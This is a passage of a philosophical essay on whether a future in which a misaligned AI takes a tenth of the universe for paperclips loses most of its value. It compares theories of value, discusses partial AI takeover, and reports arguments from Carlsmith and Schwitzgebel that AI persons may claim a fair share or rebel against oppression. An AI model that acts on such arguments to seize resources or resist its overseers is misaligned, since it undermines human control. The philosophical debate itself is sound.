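Moorhouse and MacAskill classify theories of value as fussy or easygoing by considering futures in which humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. A theory is fussy if fewer than about 1 per cent of those futures are mostly great by its standards. They conclude that most plausible theories are fussy. But even on a very fussy theory, losing a tenth of the world can mean losing only a tenth of the value, so their conclusion doesn't establish the strong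 claim that if a tenth of the world is paperclips, it is nearly worthless.

### Value in proportion to resources

On the linear view, each large region of space adds its own value to the total, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that people could ever affect at 20 billion, so the AI's tenth is 2 billion. If the other 18 billion are as good as they could be, the future scores 18/20, or 0.9.

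The linear view gives much lower scores to small futures. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left every other galaxy empty would score one 20-billionth. The world that loses a tenth to paperclips would score 0.9, which is 18 billion times higher, so anyone who holds the linear view should worry far more about humanity staying in the Milky Way than about the paperclips.

An awkward case for the linear view is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in the solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war, hardly any suffering and a restored earth. This future uses only one of about 10²² reachable stars, so on the linear view it scores about 10⁻²². A gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, scores about nine millionths, which is vastly more. In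 *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) admit that intuition strongly favours the utopia even over a 10 per cent chance of the best future, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

On theories where extra resources add less and less value, losing a tenth of all resources means losing less than a tenth of the value. Let v(x) be the value of putting a share x of all resources to the best use, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. If each further unit adds no more than the one before, the graph of v never dips below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so v(0.9) is at least 0.9. For instance, if value grows with the square root of resources, v(0.9) is about 0.95.

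A score well below 0.9 requires a theory on which the last tenth is worth more than any earlier one. If v(x) = xⁿ, the score falls to 0.5 when n is about 6.6, and to 0.05 when n is about 28. Moorhouse and MacAskill find theories of this shape very implausible, partly because such theories could justify accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. The loss of matter alone therefore gives the strong claim almost no support.

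### Whether people would use their nine tenths well

The score of 0.9 holds only if people use their share perfectly, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. If each region counts separately, the best future contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the others.

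Let e be the value people get from their resources as a fraction of what the best use would give. The one-tenth world then scores 0.9e out of a possible 1. If e is 0.1, the score is 0.09. Recovering the AI's tenth and using it in the same way would add 0.01, while learning to use the nine tenths perfectly would add 0.81. People with only a tenth of the universe would score higher, at 0.1, if they used it perfectly.

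The evidence for fat tails is mostly analogy. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have them. For experiences, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who described similar bliss during epileptic attacks. They suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports suggest that experiences differ enormously, but they don't show how many resources each kind would take to produce.

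Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about fat tails is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. This step is less secure than it looks, because the result depends on whether one holds fixed the value of the typical use or the value of the best use. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and a 90 per cent chance that the two are equally good. If the typical use is worth 1 in both cases, the best use has an expected value of about 101, so typical use captures about 1 per cent of the expected value. If the best use is worth 1 in both cases, typical use has an expected value of about 0.9, so it captures about 90 per cent.

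A second reason for doubt is that people may disagree about which uses are good, or agree and be wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of machines in constant bliss, with no autonomy or growth. If only pleasure matters, this future could be superb, and a civilisation of striving, accomplished people would be a waste by comparison. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too, the mach ​ines' future could be almost worthless. Theories of value also disagree about population size. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the best future might contain vast numbers of modestly happy beings. On critical-level theories, which count only wellbeing above some threshold and subtract any shortfall, the same beings could make the future worse than an empty one.

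The inhabitants might never notice such a mistake. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these things as wrong.

The fat-tail argument does not make good use of resources unlikely if people look for it. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) compares the best futures to aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a society that uses its nine tenths to make everyone comfortable and gives no more thought to how to use the rest.

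Fat tails are also a problem for the value scale. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives a score of 1 to the future at the 99.99th percentile, and a reader asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent of futures. If those few futures are hundreds of times better, a world that scores 0.9 counts as near-best but is still far below what is possible.

### A ceiling on value

A theory with a ceiling can avoid the linear view's harsh verdict on common-sense utopia. Let x be the number of star systems in good use, and let value be

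$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}.$$

Value can then approach 1 but never reach it, and a common-sense utopia in one star system is worth 0.5. People in the one-tenth world have 9 × 10²¹ star systems, so the value of their future falls short of 1 by about 1.1 × 10⁻²². With all 10²² star systems, it would fall short by about 10⁻²². Losing a tenth to paperclips therefore lowers the value by only about 10⁻²³, and the score is almost exactly 1.

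But if losing a tenth makes no difference on this theory, almost no other loss does either. An AI that took all but a billionth would leave people with 10¹³ star systems, and the value of their future would still be within one part in ten trillion of the ceiling. Anyone who uses a low ceiling to excuse the loss of a tenth has to excuse that AI too.

A low ceiling also makes the zero point of the scale matter more. Another commenter on the forum summary pointed out that humanity might die out only after a million pleasant years, which would be worth more than nothing. Those years hardly count on the linear view, but they could count for a great deal if one thriving star system is already halfway to the ceiling. The reply conceded that the definition of zero should at least have specified near-term extinction.

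Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. The universe is probably far larger than the part people can see, so the aliens may be very numerous. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Let A be the value that aliens produce, measured in multiples of the most humanity could add. If the ceiling is as low as before, the one-tenth world scores approximately

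$$0.9 \times \frac{A+1}{A+0.9}.$$

With no aliens this is 1. With one civilisation as rich as humanity could ever be, it is 0.95, and with a thousand it is 0.9001, almost the same as on the linear view. So the loss from the paperclips could rise from nothing to a tenth because of aliens nobody will ever meet. That is hard to accept, since the paperclips and the aliens don't affect each other.

To keep the ceiling low, a theory has to count only the difference that humanity makes. Such a theory can favor the worse plan when people don't know what aliens have done. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, and the two are equally likely. One plan adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. A second plan adds 20 units if the aliens have produced nothing and 1 unit if they have produced 10, so the universe ends up with 20 or 11. The second plan is plainly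 better for the universe, because it gives the same chance of 20 and otherwise gives 11 instead of 10. But when f is applied to the difference people make, the first plan scores 0.91 and the second only 0.73. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it a serious objection to such theories.

### A speck of suffering

A theory with a low ceiling also needs a rule for combining good and bad. Let g be the number of star systems in good use and b the number given over to suffering, and assume that a system of suffering is as bad as a system in good use is good. One rule is to subtract first and then apply the ceiling, which gives f(g − b) when there is more good than bad. Another is to apply the ceiling to good and bad separately, which gives f(g) − f(b). Inert paperclips add nothing to b, so the one-tenth world scores almost 1 under both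 rules.

The two methods give different scores as soon as anything suffers. Suppose a single star system contains suffering. On the joint method, the score does not noticeably change. On the separate method, the good is still worth almost 1, but the suffering subtracts f(1) = 0.5, so the score drops to 0.5. If common-sense utopia were worth 0.8, the same amount of suffering would lower the score to 0.2. MacAskill puts the fraction of resources that is enough to keep a future from being mostly great at one part in 10²², which for the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent.

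The separate method can even count the paperclips as an improvement, which few people would accept. Suppose that, however careful people are, one part in 10²² of whatever they control ends up as suffering. If they control everything, the future scores 0.5. If the AI turns a tenth of it into paperclips, suffering falls by a tenth, practically no good is lost, and the score rises to 1 − f(0.9), or about 0.53.

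There may also be no limit to how bad things can get. If each star system of suffering subtracts 1 from the score, no matter how many there already are, the first cancels all the good in the universe and the second makes the future worse than extinction.

The joint method doesn't give specks of badness this much weight, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it makes the score very unstable when good and bad are nearly equal. If half of the universe were blissful and the other half in torment, the two would cancel and the score would be 0. Adding one star system of happy people would raise it to 0.5, the value of a mostly great future. The joint method also tends to favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. For example, if the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, a one in 10,000 chance of it would cancel a near certainty of the best.

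Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate counting the more natural method. A reader of the forum summary disagreed, because it is unclear what to count. Every headache adds to the bad total if the units are moments, but a happy life with a thousand headaches adds nothing to it if the units are whole lives. This is a serious problem when one part in 10²² determines the score.

The same reader proposed multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that levels off. Adding one more happy star system then barely changes the score. MacAskill recognised this as a version of a theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. The one-tenth world scores almost 1 if the tenth is inert. If the tenth is as full of misery as the rest is of happiness, average welfare and the score both fall to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. That seems more sensible than either of the other results. But the theory's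 ceiling still stays low only if the aliens are left out, and MacAskill thinks the theory would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive, because the reader wanted badness to have no limit.

### Value as a product

On the theories so far, value depends mostly on how much of the world is good. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplicative model, it is the product of factors that each measure one respect in which the world is good. If the AI's tenth reduces only the factor for size, the score is 0.9. If the AI leaves seven factors at 0.9 each, it is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and the future is no longer mostly great. With ten such factors the score is about 0.35, and with 29 it is below 0.05. The strong claim could therefore be true of an AI that made everything slightly worse, if enough things mattered in this way.

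In their toy model, a future's value is the product of N independent random factors. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the average value is 1/2ᴺ, or 1/32 with five factors. Three quarters of the five-factor futures score below 0.034, and only about 1.6 per cent score at least half as much as the best feasible one. A future can score low even when its factors have a high average. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

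Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two examples as evidence that value is a product of many factors. The first is personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as it would be if many causes multiplied together. The second is someone whose life is going wonderfully except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of people who have everything. The second example supports some interaction between goods, but it is evidence against a pure product. If freedom from pain were a factor close to 0, the person's life would be worth almost nothing, and hardly anyone would say that of most people with chronic pain.

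The multiplicative model also works poorly when people are miserable. If happiness is a factor and can fall below zero, giving miserable people more autonomy lowers the product, an implication that might be tolerable. But two negative factors have a positive product, so a world that is terrible in two ways could count as good. The model makes sense only for futures in which no factor is negative.

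Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, raised a different problem in the discussion of the forum summary. If value is a product of many factors, the future will almost certainly go badly on several of them, so fixing one adds very little. In the paperclip example, recovering the AI's tenth adds 0.1 if everything else is perfect. If ten other factors stand at 0.5, the whole future is worth about 0.001 and recovering the tenth adds about 0.0001. Shulman concluded that the worlds most worth protecting are those in which value is not so fragile and people would otherwise have got things right.

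MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five. People could also concentrate on worlds in which only one factor is still wrong, or look for changes that improve all the factors together. Moorhouse added that the average value of the future would be higher if the factors rose and fell together, even if no single factor improved. If five factors always had the same value, the average future in the toy model would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32. A wise and well-run society might get most things right for the same reasons, so assuming the factors are independent probably makes the future look worse than it is.

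### Diminishing returns to copies

On most of these theories, the best future for a fixed stock of resources consists almost entirely of copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing. This resembles the endless replay that Yudkowsky imagined, except that here it counts as the best outcome. MacAskill has come to find this consequence unacceptable. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he proposes a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, on which further copies of the same kind of experience add less and less value.

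The theory places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. A good experience casts light on its own spot and the area around it. A spot gets brighter as the wellbeing near it increases, but its brightness levels off. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones, calculated the same way.

A simplified version uses a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for kinds of intense experience, and the middle one for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An intense experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A cell that receives x units has a brightness of x/(x + 1). Suppose a corner has 8 units of happiness and the middle of an adjoining side has 6. The corner's happiness gives 2 units to each of four cells, and the side's gives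 1 unit to each of six, including the same four. Four cells now have 3 units and a brightness of 0.75 each, and two have 1 unit and a brightness of 0.5 each, for a total of 4. Adding 4 units of suffering in another corner darkens four cells by 0.5 each, so the world is worth 2.

In this version, identical lives can't be worth more than 6 in total, however many there are, because one kind of experience reaches at most six cells. A varied world can approach 9, so a universe of identical blissful lives gets at most two thirds of the achievable value, even if it contains no paperclips. In the full theory, each kind of experience reaches only a tiny part of the map, so such a universe scores close to 0. This supports Yudkowsky's judgement that a future without novelty could lose almost everything, and it does so without treating novelty as a factor that multiplies the other values.

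Losing matter is much less serious than losing variety. People with nine tenths of the universe could still create every kind of life, only fewer of each. If all the resources would have given each cell 1 unit, nine tenths of them give it 0.9, and the score is about 0.95. If each cell would have received 99 units, the score is 0.999. The loss is close to a tenth only when the map is still dim. The map may well be dim in reality, because Forethought suggests that filling it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that brightness might rise almost in proportion to the number of copies until that number was enormous.

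MacAskill argues for the value of variety partly from what people want for themselves. Most people offered an extraordinarily long life would choose many wonderful experiences over one perfect experience repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He also observes that the thousandth replica of Michelangelo's *David* seems to add less value than the original did.

Several readers of MacAskill's (2026) summary in *The Saturation View* were not persuaded. Paolo Lammens argued that people cannot really imagine repetition without boredom, so they count the harm of boredom twice, once in the lives and again in the world. He saw nothing missing if the identical lives are at least as good for those who live them. Another reader applied the argument to torture. Choosing between endless torture of one kind and an alternation with a slightly worse kind, this reader wanted less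 suffering and saw no value in the variety.

Lammens also objected to how the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than any number of excellent ones. The theory assumes that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the map. Lammens called this wishful thinking, because barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill's main defence is that the map is meant to describe which variety is worth having, so moral judgement can help to draw it. This defence is consistent, but it means the map can't be independent evidence against the repugnant conclusion.

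Suffering is the hardest case for the saturation view, as MacAskill accepts. If the AI filled its whole tenth with copies of one identical torment, across 2 billion galaxies, this would affect only a minute part of the map, and the future would score almost the same as if the tenth held paperclips. Tobias Häberli, another of the readers, pointed out that torture is no less bad for its victim because similar torture has already happened elsewhere. If badness could instead add up without limit, the smallest chance of an even worse future could outweigh a near certainty of bliss. The theory was meant to avoid this kind of result. MacAskill thinks every theory must accept something implausible here.

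Häberli also objected that the value of a happy life would depend on whether distant aliens had already had similar experiences. Forethought replies that this happens only when the experiences are very alike and very numerous, so in ordinary cases the theory works like a simple sum. In an infinite universe, though, every kind of experience might already have occurred so often that more of it would add no value. Humanity's best future would then be no better than its extinction, or only infinitesimally better in a number system that allows such differences, and the one-tenth world would have no meaningful score.

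### The scores side by side

The table gives the one-tenth world's score on each theory, first if the AI's tenth contains only inert paperclips, then if it contains suffering in a single star system, and then if it contains suffering throughout. The low scores in the first column come from people using their own share badly or from losses in many respects at once, never from the missing matter alone. Nobody knows which theory is right, and how far to trust each one is a separate question.

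| Theory | Inert tenth | One star system of suffering | Whole tenth suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Linear, with people using their share a tenth as well as possible | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Ceiling on the whole universe, with many aliens | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | about 0.8 |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted jointly | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | almost 1 | 0.5 | about 0 |
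| Average welfare times a levelling function of numbers | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.8 |
| Product, with only size at 0.9 | 0.9 | no clear answer | no clear answer |
| Product, with seven factors at 0.9 | 0.48 | no clear answer | no clear answer |
| Product, with ten factors at 0.9 | 0.35 | no clear answer | no clear answer |
| Saturation view, in a finite universe | 0.9 to almost 1 | 0.9 to almost 1 | about 0 if the suffering is varied and the map full; almost unchanged if it is all identical |

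## Who loses the tenth, and whether the AI's use of it has value

Those scores depend on how much of the world an AI takes, and hardly at all on who loses it. Suppose one AI takes 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, all uninhabited. Another takes a tenth of the earth's surface. A third kills a tenth of the people now alive, about 800 million, and makes paperclips with the resources they would have used. Each AI has taken a tenth of something, but few people would call the three losses equally bad.

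### Why a share treats them alike

The outcome share ignores who held the resources, whether anyone lived there and how the AI got them. If each loss is divided by its own total, the result is always a tenth, so killing a tenth of humanity counts the same as taking a tenth of anything else. Dividing by all the resources within reach is no better, because the share lost by killing 800 million people is then almost zero. Their bodies use about two parts in 10 quadrillion of the output of the sun alone.

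Even when the tenth is measured by area, its size is a poor guide to how many people it would displace. A tenth of the earth's surface is about 51 million square kilometres. An AI could take that much of the open Pacific and displace almost nobody, while taking Asia, which is smaller, would displace more than half of humanity.

Ethical theories disagree about which loss is worst. On the linear view, losing the galaxies is by far the worst. At its present growth rate the population would recover from the killing in little more than a decade, and 800 million is less than a ten-millionth of the future lives that Bostrom thought the earth alone could support. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes two other outlooks. The first is concerned with how life goes for people who exist now or soon will, so the killing is worst and the galaxies hardly count. The second is concerned with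 the survival of the human species, so none of the three losses is very serious, because more than seven billion people would remain. The essay rejects the second outlook, which could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

### One person's loss and another's gain

People often put up with something unpleasant now for a larger benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, reason the same way about society, so they think a larger gain to one person can justify a loss to another. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats many people as if they were one. The dentist's patient gets healthier teeth in return for the pain, but someone who suffers for society may get nothing. Robert Nozick made the same complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*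 (1974), in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

This objection counts against calling the world after the killing nine tenths good. Most people in that world have lost no resources, while 800 million have lost everything. An AI that took a tenth of everyone's income would have the same share, but everyone would still be alive. The objection is much weaker for the empty galaxies, because the people who might have lived there will never exist, and on many views one cannot wrong people by failing to create them.

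Nozick drew a stricter conclusion than Rawls, who looked for principles that everyone would agree to under suitable conditions. Nozick held that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, whatever the benefit, so nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing three. Suppose a company could stop a rival's AI from killing a fifth of humanity only by releasing an AI that would kill a different tenth. A utilitarian would say the company should release it, but Nozick's principle forbids that. He left open whether rights might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and the death of a fifth of humanity would surely qualify.

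Both philosophers made the utilitarian position look sillier than it is. A utilitarian can start from the rule that smaller harms are better than larger ones, whoever suffers them, and treat the visit to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. A contributor to *Reading Nozick* (1981) pointed out that a utilitarian can hold this view without believing in a social being that enjoys the total. The utilitarian need only believe, as most people do, that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one.

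Another reply concerns what consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) should feel. *The Separateness of Persons* (2012) imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two victims and cares no more about which to save than about whether to carry a $20 bill or two tens. Her mistake is to treat people's lives as interchangeable. A better consequentialist would feel torn, because she would want each victim to live. She would also regret the death of the one she didn't save. In the same way, a loss still matters when preventing it would have meant a greater one.

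A reader asked whether Connie and the better consequentialist would ever act differently. The author thought the difference in their attitudes mattered even if they always acted the same way. That difference answers the charge that consequentialists can't see victims as individuals, but people who are about to die for the greater good may want more from a moral theory than regret.

Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, says that existing versions of the separateness-of-persons objection are often unclear, or target parts of consequentialism that its defenders can change. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes one such change, letting the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it. A developer whose AI killed 800 million people could then rank the resulting world far lower than a bystander would, so the world would no longer have a single score, which fits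 the weak form of the paperclip claim.

None of this supports the strong form. A full optimiser kills everyone, including the same 800 million. The partial killing leaves those victims no worse off than that and everyone else much better off, so one can prefer it without weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

### Taking a tenth and being given one

Nozick also concluded that the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three possible distributions of income. In the one with the largest total, A gets 4, B gets 22 and C gets 13. A utilitarian who saw only the numbers would choose it, but the numbers could come out that way because B has enslaved A and employs C as overseer.

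A split of nine tenths for people and one tenth for the AI also does not show how the AI got its share. It might have seized its tenth or earned it. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer without wronging anyone. If eight billion people each sold an AI a tenth of their claim to distant stars in return for a cure for ageing, it would have the same share as an AI that had stolen a tenth. The sellers would have no complaint, provided they understood the deal and were free to refuse it. An agreement that people accept only because the AI could otherwise take everything is closer to robbery, so a bargain over shared control can be stable without being fair.

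Nozick wavered over whether compensation could replace consent. His account of how a state might arise allowed some people to override others' rights if they fully compensated them, but on property he insisted on the owner's choice. The difference matters most for land, because the dead can't be compensated and nobody owns the galaxies yet. An AI that took people's land and made them far richer would have compensated them, but it would still have made the decision for them.

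Looking only at history also has problems. Suppose a gang builds a powerful state by murder and plunder, then repents and uses its power only to protect people's rights. How the state behaves now seems to matter more than how it began. The same might be true of an AI that seized its territory five centuries ago and has been a good neighbour ever since.

A consequentialist can explain much of the importance of consent by its effects. People usually know better than strangers what they can spare, and theft makes everyone less secure. An AI that seizes a tenth also gives people reason to fear for the rest. This explanation fails for a seizure that harms nobody and will never happen again. That is a problem for the consequentialist if the AI takes somebody's home, which still seems wrong, but not if it takes empty galaxies, which may not be wrong at all.

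### Whether the tenth could spoil the rest

An AI that wrongs nobody might still spoil more than it takes. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes of this kind organic unities. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, he thought, and bare awareness has little value either, but a person's awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. On this principle the value of the one-tenth world is

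$$V = 0.9 + 0 + w,$$

where 0.9 is the value of the human part, 0 that of the paperclips, and w whatever the combination adds or takes away. The strong claim needs a w of about −0.85 to bring the total down to 0.05.

Losing a tenth of the distant galaxies seems to mean losing roughly a tenth of their value, because life in the remaining 18 billion would go on much as it would have anyway. In this they resemble a library whose books can each be read without the others. The loss can be far greater when the parts depend on each other. A portrait missing a tenth of its canvas may lose almost all its value if the missing part is the face.

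The killing is a better candidate for a large negative w. If the survivors owe their comfort to the deaths of 800 million people and enjoy it without thinking of the dead, the combination may be worse than the sum of the deaths and the enjoyment. Moore similarly thought that taking pleasure in cruelty makes it worse. He also thought that punishing a crime could improve the whole even though punishment adds pain. By the same reasoning, a world whose survivors grieve might be better than one whose survivors have forgotten the dead, even though it contains less happiness.

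Consequentialists, of whom Moore was one, can accept all of this by counting w as part of the value of the outcome. But they can fairly ask which relation between the parts lowers the value of the whole, because the principle fits any score if w is left open. Moorhouse and MacAskill give one definite answer by treating value as a product of factors. It is hard to think of a relation that would give inert metal in distant galaxies a w of −0.85.

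### Paperclips and the minds that want them

That sum assumes that the AI's tenth is worth nothing. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* offers a reason to think so. It argues that a book of wonderful theorems, floating in an otherwise empty universe, would be a worthless lump of carbon, because a book is precious only if someone can read it. But the AI wants its paperclips, so a tenth of the universe full of them may have someone to appreciate it.

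If the AI is an unconscious mechanism, its success benefits nobody. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes a different hypothetical, a civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers who get satisfaction from their work. A person's wish for a luxury wristwatch is not obviously worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and the satisfaction either gets could matter even if the object does not.

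Let u be the value of the AI's use of its resources as a fraction of the best possible use. On the linear view, a world where the AI takes one tenth of the resources and people use the rest perfectly is worth 0.9 + 0.1u, while a complete takeover by the same AI is worth u. If u is 0.5, these values are 0.95 and 0.5, a gap of 0.45, compared with a gap of 0.9 if u is 0. The gap is smaller because the complete takeover is less bad, so it doesn't help show that the partial loss is dreadful.

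The essay gives two reasons to expect conscious AIs. First, octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Second, most theories of consciousness explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could also do. But u also depends on how much of the AI's territory is conscious. One contented mind in charge of 2 billion galaxies of metal would add almost no value per galaxy. A strict paperclip maximiser would not keep even contented workers permanently, because it could make paperclips out of them too.

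Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences, and on their view the AI may not need to be conscious for its use of the tenth to have value. They would have to decide whether an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has one satisfied preference or one for every paperclip.

The essay is more persuasive about people. Few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most of the other conscious creatures they create are bred for food, and people generally prefer to leave wild habitats alone, however much the animals there suffer. By total utilitarian standards, an AI might therefore use its galaxies better than people would use theirs. The essay concludes that the benefit of aligning AI is uncertain by those standards and possibly close to zero, but much clearer for people alive now, since nearly all of them want to stay alive.

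### Christiano on good successors

Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary, restates his distinction between being a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong or harm for its own sake, and having preferences that would make the world good if acted on. A conscious AI that covered planets with metal would deserve decent treatment even though it left little of value behind, while an unconscious AI could create a great deal of value by filling planets with happy creatures, without deserving anything itself. Christiano thought an AI's preferences would matter far more to the long-run future than its own experiences, because they would determine what most of its territory contained.

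Christiano distrusted the hope that those preferences would turn out well. Optimists think of AIs as humanity's children, who will spread through space making strange art, but he thought it just as realistic that they would resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading to maximise some equivalent of profit. Such an AI might also be better than people at seeming human, so anyone who doubted its worth would look like a moral monster. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* counters that AIs trained largely on human writing will probably absorb human ideas of what is valuable, which makes a goal as arbitrary as paperclips unlikely. The essay grants that an AI can learn a human concept without caring about it, so this supports only limited hope about u.

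Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9. A world where the AI turns its tenth into inert paperclips is also worth 0.9. He guessed that what unaligned AIs did for their own reasons might make up for a quarter of the value lost by building them, but said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. If a quarter is right, the world where the AI takes a tenth would be worth 0.925 instead of 0.9.

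Christiano's main example of a good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation until its makers hand it the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would all just swap homes, which seems better than each running a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could accept a new world and keep their old one, so the makers would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to a simulation of their own. Christiano admitted that the plan was implausible and sounded insane.

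One reader doubted that anyone understands alien societies well enough to run such a test. Another said that people would trust the simulated civilisation only because they expected its values to resemble their own, so it would in effect be aligned. That objection is partly fair, but Christiano also appealed to the golden rule, since people would want this treatment if they were in the simulation. He still preferred an aligned AI, which would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

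### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith treats the AI's share as a question of tolerance. He imagines a human sect, founded in the 1960s, whose members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. They spend their own money on making paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their garages and backyards. A liberal society tolerates them, as it tolerates people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. If they came to own a tenth of everything by honest work, most of their neighbours would probably just find it odd.

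Carlsmith then imagines the sect prospering until it controls most of the future's resources, without breaking a law or hurting anyone. Other people keep ample and secure property, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that it differs in kind from killing people and taking their things, because the distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense. Losing them to the sect is like losing a race to settle empty territory, and it does not justify the violence people may use against an invader.

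Carlsmith stresses that he does not expect misaligned AIs to behave like the sect. The example shows that the justified response to an AI depends on what people lose. People could justifiably fight an AI that was killing a tenth of humanity or driving them off their land. If an AI had peacefully settled a tenth of the galaxies, they could compete, bargain or complain of the waste, but they would be the aggressors if they attacked. This tolerance does not extend to cruelty. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith would protect digital minds in the same way, so an AI would have no right to fill its tenth with suffering.

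Carlsmith also asks whether such an AI might be entitled to a say in the future. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, so far as their wishes would agree. He wanted to include all of humanity, not only the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons apply to any AIs that already share the world with people and count morally, even if their values are very different. In his view, excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards would mean excluding many humans as well.

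If that is right, a tenth of the world could be an AI's fair share, and taking it back would then be theft. The size of a fair share would be hard to settle. Equal shares per head would work badly, since an AI could increase its claim by copying itself.

Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, arguing that an AI person should respect itself enough to put its own interests first on some occasions, and to rebel if people oppress it badly enough. Designing it to want nothing except to serve people would be like creating a race of happy slaves. On this view, developers should not try to remove every difference between an AI person's goals and human ones. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable development must avoid both creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and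 mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. Developers could avoid both by not building AIs that might be persons until people know how to treat them, which is roughly what Yudkowsky advised in 2008. These arguments don't protect an AI that is only a mechanism, so applying them requires telling such AIs apart from persons.

### How far people agree with one another

Measuring an AI against "human values" assumes that people share one set of values. Carlsmith doubts that this assumption is compatible with the usual argument for the fragility of value, which holds that two goals that agree in ordinary situations diverge under extreme optimisation. That reasoning applies to people as well as machines, so if every AI whose values differ slightly from a person's is unacceptable for this reason, so are most other people.

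AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If they had much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral views to the train lines around San Francisco, which all run from Balboa Park to West Oakland before separating, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs.

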